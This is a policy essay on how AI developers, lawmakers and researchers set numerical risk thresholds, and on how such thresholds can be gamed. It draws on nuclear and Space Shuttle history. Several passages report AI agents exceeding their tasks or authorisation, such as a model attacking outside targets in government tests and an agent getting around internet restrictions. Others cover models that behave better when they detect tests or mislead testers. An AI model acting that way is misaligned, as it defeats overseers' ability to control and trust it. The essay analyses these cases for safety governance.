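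OpenAI therefore treated its highest threshold as a point at which to add safeguards, not as an absolute limit on what it would build. Many capability thresholds work this way, and the approach is not unreasonable. But whether the release was safe then depends on how good the safeguards have to be. OpenAI's framework requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but does not specify what probability of harm would be low enough.

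Britain's AI Security Institute tested an earlier version of Astra with OpenAI's filters for dangerous hacking requests switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its task through software those targets relied on, although nobody had asked it to. An older OpenAI model did so in 6.3%. Estimating a yearly risk from these results would also require knowing how often people give the released model similar tasks, how often the filters fail, and how often such an attack would cause severe harm. The test shows that the model is more dangerous than its predecessor, but not how much risk OpenAI accepted.

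A few weeks of testing against human attackers seems unlikely to have established a bound as low as one in a million. OpenAI was probably either relying on other arguments or content with a much weaker bound.

By contrast, OpenAI shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026), which cited *The Wall Street Journal*. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

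OpenAI's tolerance may not lie between the risks of the two models, because those risks were of different kinds. The main worry about Astra was that people would misuse it, while the worry about GPT-6.1 Astra was that it would exceed its instructions, and a company may accept different amounts of each. OpenAI may also have become stricter between the two models, since it found in September that another of its agents had got around the restrictions on its internet access.

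The benefits differ as well. Suppose that a severe harm would cost $200 billion, which fits OpenAI's definition, and that the release of Astra was worth $20 billion to everyone who gained from it. Someone weighing only costs and benefits would accept a risk of up to 10%. GPT-6.1 Astra would have replaced a model that customers could already use, so releasing it might have added only $2 billion, which would justify a risk of up to 1%. With these invented figures, a company could consistently release the first model at a risk of 5% and withhold the second at 2%, so the withheld model was not necessarily the more dangerous one.

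### What the laws quantify

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a cause listed in the law, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control.

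The figure of 50 allows a direct comparison with HSE's limit of one in 5,000 per year for accidents that kill 50 or more people. California has specified the number of people but not the probability, which it describes only as "material". A court could reasonably consider one in 100 material and one in a billion immaterial, but developers have little guidance on the probabilities in between. The severity also differs slightly, because California counts serious injuries as well as deaths.

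The state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. If a company had promised to keep a risk below one in 10,000, a prosecutor could at least ask for its estimate, but a violation would be much harder to prove if the company had promised only to keep the risk "acceptable".

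New York's RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or of at least $1 billion of damage. Amendments in 2026 removed this ban and replaced most of the Act with wording based on California's law. They also lowered the threshold from 100 victims to 50. The amended law takes effect in January 2027. Lawmakers debated how severe the harm had to be and the consequences of breaking the law, but neither version specified a probability of harm.

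Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks". They can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025, which asks them to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. They may express the estimate as a probability distribution, as a score or in words, and the EU doesn't set the severity in deaths or dollars.

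Each developer must then define levels of risk and explain how it will use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The levels must be measurable and based on the model's abilities, although the developer may add estimates of risk. At least one must be a level the model has not yet reached. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must take appropriate steps to make it acceptable before going ahead.

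The code also requires a *safety margin* to allow for abilities that the tests missed, later improvements to the model and safeguards that are weaker than expected. For example, a developer might consider a model unacceptable if it scores 70 on a test of laboratory skills. If testers may have underestimated the score by ten points, the developer should act at 60. The margin allows for error in measuring the model, but it doesn't show that 70 is the right limit. Checking the limit would require knowing how likely a disaster is at 70 and the highest likelihood that is acceptable, which the code leaves the developer to decide.

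The European code therefore requires companies to explain more of their reasoning than the American laws do, but it defines the harm less specifically. A regulator could combine the two approaches by requiring an estimate of the yearly probability that more than 50 people die, but would still need a limit to compare the estimate with.

### The Berkeley proposals

To help companies and governments fill such gaps, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed thresholds for eight kinds of harm, including weapons, cyberattacks, deception, discrimination and mass unemployment. Their list is broader than most companies' because they think gradual damage to society can be as intolerable as a single disaster.

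Most of the thresholds describe an ability or an outcome. A model reaches the threshold for weapons of mass destruction if it is "substantially more useful" than sources such as scientific papers and technical manuals. It reaches the threshold for deception if it can substantially and persistently mislead its testers about its abilities or safety. Raman and colleagues define "substantial" as more than detectable, since a good test may pick up an improvement too small to matter.

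They want developers to leave a wide margin. For a model that a company plans to let anyone download, for instance, they suggest a threshold about halfway to the level of a human expert, because the company cannot withdraw the model later and users can easily remove its safeguards. They also reject using other companies' models as the only baseline, since each new model could then be slightly more dangerous than the last.

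According to Stelling and colleagues, the frameworks of both OpenAI and Anthropic had clauses that allowed the companies to take account of competitors with weaker safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would add little risk if a competitor had already released an equally dangerous one.

Raman and colleagues accept that their thresholds should ideally include a tolerance and a likelihood. Their example for loss of control is a model that speeds up AI research by "y%" with a "z%" increase in the likelihood of losing control, but they don't give values for y or z. They argue that reliable estimates are lacking and that it is better to have "good, not perfect" thresholds in time. They concede that a novice's access to knowledge about weapons might be tolerable if the novice had almost no chance of obtaining the materials. But because nobody can estimate that chance well, they would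 base the threshold on access to the knowledge alone.

That is a cautious way to deal with a missing probability, but it still involves choosing one, because basing a threshold on knowledge alone means treating the chance of obtaining the materials as high enough to matter. Some of the thresholds would also be very strict if taken literally. One is crossed when a model complies with requests for illegal toxic content, which nearly any model will do if enough people try. To use this threshold, a regulator would have to specify how often a model may comply with such requests.

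The clearest figures in the proposals concern discrimination. Raman and colleagues usually regard a difference between groups as minor if a model leads to good outcomes for one group at 0.8 to 1.2 times the rate for another. Numerical limits are much easier to set for harms that happen often enough to count. A company that uses AI to approve loans, for example, makes thousands of decisions a year, so auditors can check whether its ratio falls within that range.

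| Source | How severe the harm must be | How likely it may be |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| xAI's framework | more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion | not stated |
| Google DeepMind's framework | "severe harm" | "heightened risk" |
| Anthropic's rewritten policy | catastrophic | "reliably low" |
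| California's SB 53 | more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | "foreseeable and material" |
| EU code of practice | systemic risks, with no set number of deaths | "acceptable", as each developer defines it |
| Raman and colleagues | differs for each kind of harm | left as x, y and z |
| Campos and colleagues, as an example | damage to critical infrastructure | 10% per year |

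### The case for leaving the probability out

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not rely on probabilities of human extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they consider how a forecaster might justify such a number to a sceptic. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers, but nothing resembling extinction by AI has happened. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a huge asteroid impact from thousands of small ones, because they know how the frequency of impacts changes with their size. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI, so forecasters have only their own judgement to rely on.

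Estimates of the risk that AI will cause human extinction vary widely. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and experienced forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another about the risk by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the forecasters. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk at 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasters put it too close to zero to show on the organisers' graph.

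A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show whether to trust their estimates of very unlikely risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who are equally good except that one never gives a probability below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell from their scores, with reasonable confidence, which forecaster was better.

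They also object on political grounds, arguing that governments should not restrict people's freedom, for example by banning the publication of AI models, on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They don't object to companies using forecasts in their own decisions.

Their criticism of the estimates is persuasive for extinction but applies less to fraud or ordinary cyberattacks, which happen often enough to provide data. How much the criticism matters also depends on the risk limit. If a government accepted a 1% risk of extinction by 2100, AI would pass by the median forecaster's estimate and fail by the median AI expert's, so the government would have little basis for a decision. But if it adopted the looser end of Russell's range, one in 100 million per year, the disagreement would hardly matter, because AI would fail by any estimate that wasn't extremely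 close to zero. Even the forecasters' 0.38%, spread evenly over the years to 2100, is about 5,000 times too high.

The political objection is weaker. A government that allows a dangerous technology because estimates of its risk are unreliable still exposes people to that risk, and they could reasonably reject the belief that it is small. Narayanan and Kapoor's principle protects people from the state's restrictions but not from the risks they impose on one another, and laws about drunk driving and food safety exist largely to protect people from those risks.

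Industry takes a more moderate position. The Frontier Model Forum describes capability thresholds as a compromise while risk estimates remain so uncertain, and expects risk thresholds to offer a more direct basis for decisions if better methods appear. Koessler and colleagues likewise want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. Following their advice would require companies to write risk thresholds, which they generally do not do now.

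### Does silence imply confidence?

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, which Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote for MIRI, argues that leaving out the probability is itself a strong claim. The views are their own, not the institute's. They reviewed five frameworks published between 2023 and early 2025 and found that none stated how much remaining risk was acceptable or described a process for estimating it.

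They want a company to estimate the chance that it fails to anticipate a dangerous ability, that it anticipates the ability but fails to detect it, and that it detects the ability but cannot make the model safe. Suppose, for illustration, that the chances are 10%, 10% and 20%. The chance that at least one step fails is

1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.35,

or about 35%. To keep it below 1%, the company would need to hold each chance to about one in 300. A company that treats a model as safe because it passed the tests is therefore assuming either that all three steps are very reliable or that a failure would seldom lead to disaster. The second assumption may be true, since someone also has to misuse the model or the model has to do something harmful. But it is another probability that the framework doesn't give.

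Collman and colleagues' best example is an AI that is extraordinarily good at persuasion. Anthropic acknowledged this risk but left it out of its commitments because it was not yet well enough understood. They reply that a company could justify leaving it out by showing that the risk was below some percentage, but not by pointing out that nobody understands it. They are right, because a poor understanding of a risk is no evidence that the risk is small.

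Collman and colleagues also ask for numerical estimates of every source of risk, including those nobody has thought of, even if the numbers are guesses. It is hard to see how anyone could check such a guess, and Narayanan and Kapoor would say that it is only a feeling expressed as a number. Collman and colleagues expect critics to dispute the companies' numbers, and consider that one of the main reasons to publish them.

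A company's guess about a risk can still show how much risk it will accept. If a company wrote that it put the risk from extreme persuasion between 0.01% and 5%, and that it would release the model anywhere in that range, readers would learn very little about the actual risk from persuasion, but they would know that the company was willing to accept 5%.

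## How a threshold can be gamed

A company that publishes a limit of 5% has a reason to keep its own estimates below 5%. Koessler and colleagues count this among the main arguments against risk thresholds, because estimating the risk from AI takes so much judgement that a company can get the result it wants and still look rigorous. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, companies playing down risks ranked second among seven possible problems with thresholds, after conflicts of interest.

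At the chemical plant, the engineer's bound on the chance of a deadly leak was one in 100,000 per year, which is ten times the regulator's limit. The managers could get under the limit without making anything safer in four ways:

- They could shade the estimate, for instance by assuming that the sensors fail a tenth as often.
- They could narrow the scenarios, by leaving out sabotage and maintenance errors.
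- They could split the risk, by dividing the plant into ten units and applying the limit to each one.
- They could choose a flattering baseline, by counting only the risk that the AI adds compared with human operators. If the operators would cause such a leak once in a thousand years, the AI adds no risk at all.

The company can do all of this without lying. Suppose it commissions five honest, independent teams, and each team's estimate is equally likely to be right, ten times too high or ten times too low. There is an 87% chance that at least one estimate is ten times too low, and if the company uses that one, it can truthfully say that it relied on a professional estimate.

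### The Space Shuttle estimates

After the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing seven astronauts, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he wrote that NASA's estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly one in 100, among working engineers, to one in 100,000, among managers. At one in 100,000, he pointed out, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

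By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68. The chance of losing at least two was about 39% by the engineers' figure and about one in a million by the managers' figure.

Before the accident, though, the flight record could not have shown whether the engineers or the managers were right about the risk. *Challenger* broke up on the programme's 25th flight. If the risk was one in 100 per flight, there was a 79% chance that the first 24 flights would all return safely, so both groups would have expected a clean record.

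The managers may not have been gaming anything. Feynman thought they might have wanted to reassure the government and protect their funding, or might have sincerely believed their figure. An outsider who saw only the figure could not have told which.

### Why testing rarely exposes a low estimate

If each trial of a system fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives

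n ≈ 3/p,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. This is why the automated car needed about three million clean miles to show, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below one in a million. If it had failed once along the way, it would have needed about 4.7 million in total.

Suppose a company claims that a safeguard fails once in a million attempts, when it really fails once in 10,000. An auditor who runs 1,000 trials has a 90% chance of seeing no failures. That result fits the company's claim, but it also fits a failure rate as high as one in 330. To have a 95% chance of catching the company, the auditor would need about 30,000 trials, even though the claim is wrong by a factor of 100.

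In 1993, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that the testing time required makes it impossible to measure the reliability of software on which lives depend. One common target for the flight-critical parts of an airliner was at most one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take 30 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 3,400 years with 1,000 copies running day and night. Butler and Finelli found that statistical models of how software improves as programmers remove bugs did not avoid the problem. Neither did having separate teams write several versions of the same program, because that approach relies on the versions failing independently, which nobody can confirm by experiment when failures are so rare.

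A company can use the same assumption, that detectors fail independently, to understate its risk. If the two detectors each miss one dangerous input in 1,000, then under independence they together miss one in a million. But if one in ten of the inputs that get past the first also gets past the second, they together miss one in 10,000. Assuming independence therefore lowers the estimate by a factor of 100, and confirming the lower figure directly would take three million trials.

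Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concluded that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software in its most demanding safety category, but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

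Testing is even less informative for AI. The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble real use, but attackers choose their inputs to find the rare failures. A model may also detect that it is being tested. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports this as one of the concerns of 22 experts at a workshop. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, three million trials without a failure may show only how it behaves in tests.

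### How far honest estimates differ

People who estimate AI risks rely heavily on expert judgement because there is little direct evidence, so a company can lower its estimate by choosing which experts to ask.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, gave two groups of cybersecurity experts the same description of the hardest hacking puzzle an imaginary AI model could solve. They asked how likely a criminal gang would be to create working malware with the model's help, and told the experts that the gang's chance without AI was 25%. When the puzzle was one that had taken the fastest human team about four hours, three experts in one group settled on 55–60%, at least 30 percentage points above the chance without AI, while two in the other group settled on 33%, eight points above it.

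Discussion within each group widened the gap between the groups' average estimates from 18 points to 25. The first group reasoned that many gangs lack technical skill and would gain a lot from such a model. The second thought that skill at isolated puzzles helps little with the messy work of building real malware. Five people are too few to show how experts in general would divide, but a company free to pick one of these groups could have chosen the one whose estimate suited it.

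The method used to estimate risk can affect the result as much as the choice of experts. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked nine human experts and a language model given five different expert personas to estimate how AI would affect ransomware attacks on smaller companies. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Once the researchers had combined all the estimates, the humans' figure for the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

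Someone who wants a lower estimate can also get one by making modest cuts to each factor in a model that multiplies them. With ten factors, cutting each by 20% lowers the result by almost 90%, although no single change looks outrageous. Jackson and colleagues warn that when data are scarce, small changes in assumptions can produce large differences in the result. Nobody can check which result was right, because the catastrophes in question have not happened.

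Even after experts have given their estimates, a company can choose whether to use the median or the mean. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or a similarly severe loss of power was 5%, but Kestin and Soares report a mean of 16.2%. A company with a limit of 10% would therefore pass if it used the median but not if it used the mean.

### Omitted scenarios, separate limits and convenient baselines

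A company whose risk is above the limit can also pass with figures that are all correct. Any risk model covers only some of the ways harm could occur, so Jackson and colleagues think many current methods may produce lower bounds on the risk. To show that a risk is below a limit, a company needs an upper bound. If an AI system could cause a catastrophe in ten ways, each with a one-in-40,000 chance per year, the total risk is about one in 4,000 per year. A company that models only three of the ten will report about one in 13,000 and appear to meet a limit of one in 10,000.

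In cybersecurity, an outsider can look for gaps by comparing the company's scenarios with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for biological weapons, manipulation or loss of control. Companies have a legitimate reason to keep some scenarios secret, since a detailed description could help an attacker. But if a company keeps the whole list secret, outsiders can't tell which scenarios are missing.

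A developer can game a threshold by splitting its risk across several limits, even if it reports every risk. It could sell one model as separate products for chemists, programmers and lawyers, or treat every update as a new model, and claim a separate allowance for each. As with the industry's risk budget, 100 separate limits of one in 10,000 per year allow a total risk of about one in 100, but an auditor who checked any one of the 100 reports would find nothing wrong with it.

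When a limit applies to marginal risk, the increase over a baseline, the company must choose two uncertain numbers, the risk with AI and the risk without it. The cautious group in the malware study put the gang's chance of success at 33% with AI and 25% without it, an increase of eight percentage points. An analyst who kept the 33% but set the baseline at 30% would report an increase of only three points. The true baseline is also becoming harder to find. Jackson and colleagues expect reliable data on attacks without AI to become scarcer as criminals adopt it, so researchers may have to run experiments with recruited participants instead.

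A comparison can also make AI look safer than it is by accident. In two of the nine scenarios in the study by Murray, Quarks and colleagues, access to current AI appeared to *reduce* the total risk. This was partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead attackers or slow them down. But the experts had also given narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the ones used for the baseline, which removed some of the worst cases. For example, suppose an attack without AI has a 90% chance of doing $1 million of damage and a 10% chance of doing $100 million. The average is about $11 million. If an expert puts the damage with AI at $2 million and forgets about the rare disaster, the typical damage has doubled but the average has fallen by more than 80%.

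### What would make gaming harder

The obvious defence against shading is to have someone else make the estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators verify companies' figures or require them to use more assessors, including outsiders with varied backgrounds. Participants in the workshop added that an organisation that sells services to a developer should not later audit that developer. Jackson and colleagues mention assigning evaluators at random. Random assignment would stop a company from choosing the more lenient of the two malware groups, but the company would still get that group half the time.

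Independent experts may be biased too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 AI risk specialists, warns that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists may give less accurate probabilities than practised forecasters. A regulator could average the estimates of several panels, but it would need to choose the panels before seeing their answers.

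Fixing the method in advance makes all four kinds of gaming harder. A company would register its scenarios, its baseline, how it chooses experts and whether it uses the mean or the median before anyone produced an estimate. Researchers already standardise part of the process. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a procedure, meant to reduce overconfidence, in which each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range.

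A company could still register a method that favours it, and even a suitable method may not work for next year's models. Participants in the workshop generally wanted methods updated after important changes, such as the release of a much more capable model, as well as on fixed dates. But each update gives the company another chance to choose convenient assumptions, so someone outside the company should have to approve it.

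Having different people assess each part of a risk estimate can make it harder to aim for a particular total. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a biological attack, which a company could divide into having the idea, acquiring the agent, magnifying it, formulating it and releasing it. A different person would assess each step, and would find it hard to know what estimate the company needed to stay below the threshold.

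The separate estimates are hard to combine. Suppose five assessors each examine one step and correctly find that one group in ten could complete it. Multiplying their answers gives one in 100,000, but the right answer is one in ten if the same skilled tenth of groups can complete every step. The ransomware study partly avoided this mistake by asking for the chance of success at each step *given* success at the previous one. Somebody still has to decide what the steps are and how they connect, and that person can see the total.

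A single limit on total risk, like the one the FAA adopted for rocket launches, removes the benefit of splitting one category of harm into ten, because all ten count toward the same limit. But it gives a developer more reason to omit a scenario. Besides avoiding a test, as it would under separate limits, the developer leaves more of the total limit available for other risks.

Incidents can be used to check a risk model without relying on anyone's judgement about catastrophes, because a model that predicts catastrophes should usually predict smaller failures too. If a company's model implied two serious safeguard failures a year and 20 happened, the company would have to revise the model. The shuttle engineers had evidence of this kind. They had found damaged seals after several earlier flights, and that damage was more informative than the fact that the flights had returned safely.

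However, some catastrophes may have no smaller version, and companies may not report the failures they have. Even when an attack becomes public, investigators may struggle to tell how much AI contributed. Workshop participants pointed to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because airlines hesitated to share data directly with their regulator. A similar neutral body for AI might receive more reports, but if companies' limits depended on the number of incidents, companies would have a reason to understate that number too.

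Under liability, unlike under a threshold, a company that has to pay for a disaster can't reduce the bill by having estimated a low risk beforehand. But liability is a weak deterrent to enormous harms, because a company can't pay more than it has, so it may profit on average from taking a risk even if it knows the true probability.

Liability can also discourage honest estimates, since a high figure in a company's files could be used against it in court. Workshop participants suggested legal protection for those who disclose risks in good faith. The protection would have to be narrow, because a company would have even more to gain from a low estimate if meeting a threshold shielded it from lawsuits.

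### Are capability thresholds and verbal ratings any harder to game?

Capability thresholds are harder to game in one respect, because an outsider with access to the model can rerun a test. Koessler and colleagues also consider test results much less uncertain than risk estimates. But a developer could train the model to refuse the test's questions, or make little effort to find out what it can do. The developer may also have some freedom to decide what counts as success. For example, a model that solves a task on one attempt in ten has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts. The experts in the malware study raised this ambiguity when they asked whether the imaginary model could solve each puzzle once or consistently.

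Where a capability threshold is set can also depend on a risk estimate. Suppose a regulator required safeguards once a model raised the gang's chance of success by ten percentage points. The more worried group of experts would have required them once a model could solve a puzzle that took the fastest human team 42 minutes. The other group would not have required them even for a model that could solve the four-hour puzzle. A company could therefore shade the risk estimate in its own favor earlier, when it sets the threshold. This is still an improvement if it sets the threshold before building the model, when it has less at stake.

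Outsiders can easily verify compute thresholds, but some participants in the survey by Schuett and colleagues thought companies could game these too. For example, a developer could stop training just below the limit.

Verbal ratings offer the least protection against gaming. Jackson and colleagues note that a phrase such as "meaningful uplift", a common description of the help a model might give someone making a biological weapon, is too vague for regulators to enforce consistently. A company that calls a risk "very low" has no need to bias its estimate, because almost nothing short of a disaster could prove it wrong. Because NASA's managers gave a number instead of just calling the shuttle very safe, Feynman could convert it into 300 years of daily launches and ask why they believed it.

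## Does a stated number make people complacent?

A number can do harm even if nobody has gamed it. A manager who sincerely believed that NASA would lose one shuttle in 100,000 flights had little reason to worry about a damaged seal. Critics of risk thresholds fear that a published limit would have a similar effect on AI, but the charge of complacency combines three separate claims:

- Operators stop making a system safer once its estimated risk is below the limit.
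- Officials and the public take "below the limit" to mean "safe".
- Talking about one risk as tolerable makes larger risks seem normal.

If operators stop improving once they meet a stated limit, their risk estimates should cluster just below it, or their spending on safety should fall after they reach it. Evidence that people confuse "below the limit" with "safe" could come from official statements, or from experiments in which people read about a limit. If hearing a number makes larger risks seem normal, people should accept more risk after hearing one. All of this evidence needs a comparison with people who have no number, because they may be complacent too.

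### Reactors and meteorites

In 1975 the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, published the Reactor Safety Study, usually known as WASH-1400. The engineer Norman Rasmussen and his team listed faults that might start an accident, such as a broken pipe, and worked out which safety systems would then have to fail for the reactor's core to melt. They combined the probabilities and estimated about one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years. They expected most meltdowns to kill few people, if any, in the short term. The executive summary estimated that, with 100 reactors operating, an accident would kill 1,000 or more people about once in a million years, roughly as often as a meteorite would kill that many.

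The NRC publicised the study with more comparisons of this kind. Its original press release put the chance of someone living near a reactor dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion per year, according to a statement the commission's chairman later sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). That is 5,000 times lower than the risk that Britain's HSE treats as very low.

A review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but found that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. Data were often scarce, and Rasmussen's team had no good way to estimate the chance that one cause would disable several safety systems at once. The summary also did not adequately convey how much harm an accident could do. Lewis told the commission that the summary was really a public statement that reactors were safe, and that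 it should never have been attached to the study.

Understating the uncertainty also made the risk look smaller. Suppose an engineer's median estimate of an accident's probability is one in a million per year, and she is 95% sure that the true figure is at most ten times that. If her uncertainty about the logarithm of the probability follows a normal distribution, a common assumption in such studies, the mean is about 2.7 in a million. If the 95% limit should have been 100 times the median, the mean should have been about 50 in a million, with the same median.

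On 18 January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the study's overall risk estimate reliable. But it supported wider use of the study's method, for instance to compare designs. Lewis's group had called the study a substantial advance and its method the best available wherever there were enough data. Rasmussen's team had also found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that regulators worried about most.

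Ten weeks later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. By then, American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years. At the estimated rate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one by then was about 2.5%, low enough to cast doubt on the estimate but not to refute it.

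The episode is good evidence that people took a low number to mean "safe". According to *NRC withdraws rassmussen summary endorsement* (1979), people quoted the summary extensively to show that reactors were extremely safe, and Rasmussen was still doing so in autumn 1978. There is much less evidence that the number made anyone at Three Mile Island careless. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, thought that years of operation without harm to the public had turned a belief in safety into a conviction, and that companies concentrated on satisfying many detailed regulations instead of on safety itself. American companies were therefore already doing no more than regulations required before the NRC adopted its numerical safety goals in 1986. Regulators might even have been better prepared if they had paid more attention to the study's discussion of small leaks.

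### Japan's belief in absolute safety

Before 2011, the Japanese nuclear industry rarely discussed how much risk was acceptable, because it maintained that a severe accident would not happen. The *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012) of the government-appointed Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations describes a "myth of safety" shared by officials and the Tokyo Electric Power Company, which ran the Fukushima plant. Plans for severe accidents covered faults that began inside a plant, but not earthquakes or tsunamis. Planners had labelled extremely rare events "residual risk" and discussed them little after that. A separate, independent inquiry considered the myth of absolute safety the underlying cause of the disaster, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

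The safety myth also gave people a reason not to make plants safer. The political scientist Suzuki (2026), in *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, quotes the parliamentary inquiry's finding that regulators and companies had loudly insisted that safety was "guaranteed". They therefore shared an interest in avoiding lawsuits and shutdowns, and repeatedly weakened or postponed rules that might have threatened a running reactor. Building a higher sea wall would have suggested that the plant had been unsafe all along, whereas a company that had admitted to a one-in-10,000 chance of a meltdown could have built the wall without contradicting itself.

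Still, Fukushima is an imperfect test of what happens without numbers, because Japanese officials had drafted numerical safety goals in 2003 and 2006, though they never made them part of the regulations. In 2008, TEPCO's own calculations showed that a tsunami more than 15 metres high could reach the site, and its managers postponed acting. A number is little help if the people responsible are free to set it aside. In the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, the inquiry's chairman also blamed the fact that the same bureaucracy both promoted and regulated nuclear power. He added habits he considered ingrained in Japanese culture, such as reluctance to question authority. The cultural explanation is less convincing, since Kemeny's commission had found much the same conviction among Americans.

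Japan's new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, agreed on numerical goals in 2013. One is that an accident releasing more than 100 terabecquerels of radioactive caesium-137, about a hundredth of the Fukushima release, should happen no more than once in a million reactor-years. Unlike a limit on deaths, this goal covers accidents that kill nobody immediately but make a region uninhabitable. The goals are a reference for the regulator rather than legal limits, and experts were still discussing in 2026 whether to adopt them formally.

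Japanese companies must meet a long list of engineering requirements instead, which Suzuki compares to homework. Once a company has completed the list, everyone treats its plant as safe, even though the regulator may have overlooked something. In 2019 a TEPCO executive told Suzuki's commission that once a plant had met certain requirements, neither the companies nor the regulator saw a need to do more. One interview is weak evidence, but it directly supports the claim that operators stop improving safety once they meet the limit. But the limit here was a checklist, so complacency is not specific to probabilities.

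Officials also equated compliance with safety. In a 2013 national report, the Nuclear Regulation Authority said it could halt any reactor that did not meet its standards, and concluded that no reactor would run "without its safety having first been ensured". The authority's chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, was more careful in July 2014, when he said that the Sendai plant met the new standards but that he would not call it safe. Government ministers still described the reactors to be restarted as ones whose safety the authority had confirmed.

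### What people do below a limit

Zheng, Narukawa and colleagues (2026) develop this complaint most fully in *A Proposed Hierarchical Safety Goal Framework for Japan*. Japanese companies, they point out, estimate their reactors' chance of core damage at between one in a million and one in 100,000 per year. The usual international target of one in 10,000 would therefore give the companies no reason to improve, and might foster a new safety myth. They think a target of one in a million could be worse, because companies might adjust their analyses until they passed.

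This argument is about incentives, and the available figures do not show that operators stop at the target. *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants "So Safe"?* (Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists risk estimates for 26 American reactors, all subject to the NRC's target of one in 10,000. If the owners had stopped improving their reactors once they met the target, most estimates should be just below it. Only one is within a factor of two of it, and half are below one in 70,000. But the estimates leave out earthquakes, fires and, where possible, floods, so the full risks are closer to the target. The owners also had a separate reason to be careful, since a meltdown destroys a very expensive asset.

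Narukawa and colleagues provide a better reason not to relax. The risk estimates for the 11 Japanese reactors they studied are, on average, about a tenth of those for similar American reactors. Earlier research suggests that the largest addition to Japanese plants since Fukushima, a backup facility for severe accidents, cuts the risk by only about half. The rest of the gap seems to come partly from assumptions, such as lower failure rates for pumps and generators. The average Japanese estimate is about one-fortieth of the target of one in 10,000, but nobody knows how much of that margin is real.

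Economists have studied behaviour near a limit more directly for water pollution. In the early 1990s, American pulp and paper mills discharged only about half as much as their permits allowed, according to McClelland and Horowitz. One likely reason is that discharges vary from day to day, so a mill that aimed exactly at its limit would often exceed it. Shimshack and Ward later found that when a regulator fined one mill, others that were already within their limits cut their discharges further. These companies kept a margin because inspectors could measure their discharges. An AI company with a limit on the yearly chance of catastrophe has no such reason to leave a margin, because its estimate doesn't vary from day to day and an estimate just below the limit passes as easily as one far below it.

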